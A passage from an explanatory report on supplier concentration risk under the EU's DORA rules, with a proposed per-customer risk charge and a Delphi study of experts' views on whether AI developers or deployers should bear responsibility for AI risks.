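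Designation lets the EU authorities request information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances. How much control this provides is uncertain. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' influence over cloud providers could still be limited, although the list includes some EU subsidiaries. In both regimes, financial firms remain responsible for managing risks from their own suppliers.

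Outside suppliers also account for only a third of technology failures, according to the first annual report under DORA, as reported in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). That figure counts failures of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how much damage attackers could do through a shared supplier.

Nagaraj and Lee want regulators to go further and charge firms more as reliance on one supplier grows. In their earlier illustration, with 100 deployments and $1,000 of harm to each, the chance of a successful attack was 5%. One more customer would raise that chance by 0.05 percentage points, adding $50 to the other customers' combined expected losses. With 200 deployments, a new customer would add $100. Charging this amount would make each new customer pay for the risk it creates for the others. But the charge could backfire if it drove firms to small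 suppliers with much weaker security.

### Responsibility among developers and deployers

Regulators have started with cloud companies, but many experts put more responsibility on the developers of AI models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. The study ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, who scored how responsible different groups were for addressing each of 24 kinds of AI risk, including security vulnerabilities, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

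The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies the same on most. Members of the public affected by AI scored only 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them and the users of AI the most vulnerable. The experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data.

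Saeri and colleagues favour preventing harm at the source, because one improvement to a model can reduce many risks at once. They argue that deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the most severe harms. But they don't expect developers to do enough voluntarily, since a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the burden while others get much of the benefit. Supplier A faced the same problem in the earlier example.

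The argument about deployers is stronger for flaws in the model, which they usually can't repair, than for attacks that depend on what the model is allowed to do. A developer can make an assistant harder to fool, but the company using it decides whether it may pay invoices without approval and whether its credentials give it access to every segment. The experts rated broad categories of risk, so their scores don't establish how to divide responsibility for a particular attack. The study's funder, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, could benefit if responsibility fell on developers rather than on the firms that use their models. The bank reviewed the study's design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the analysis or the reporting.
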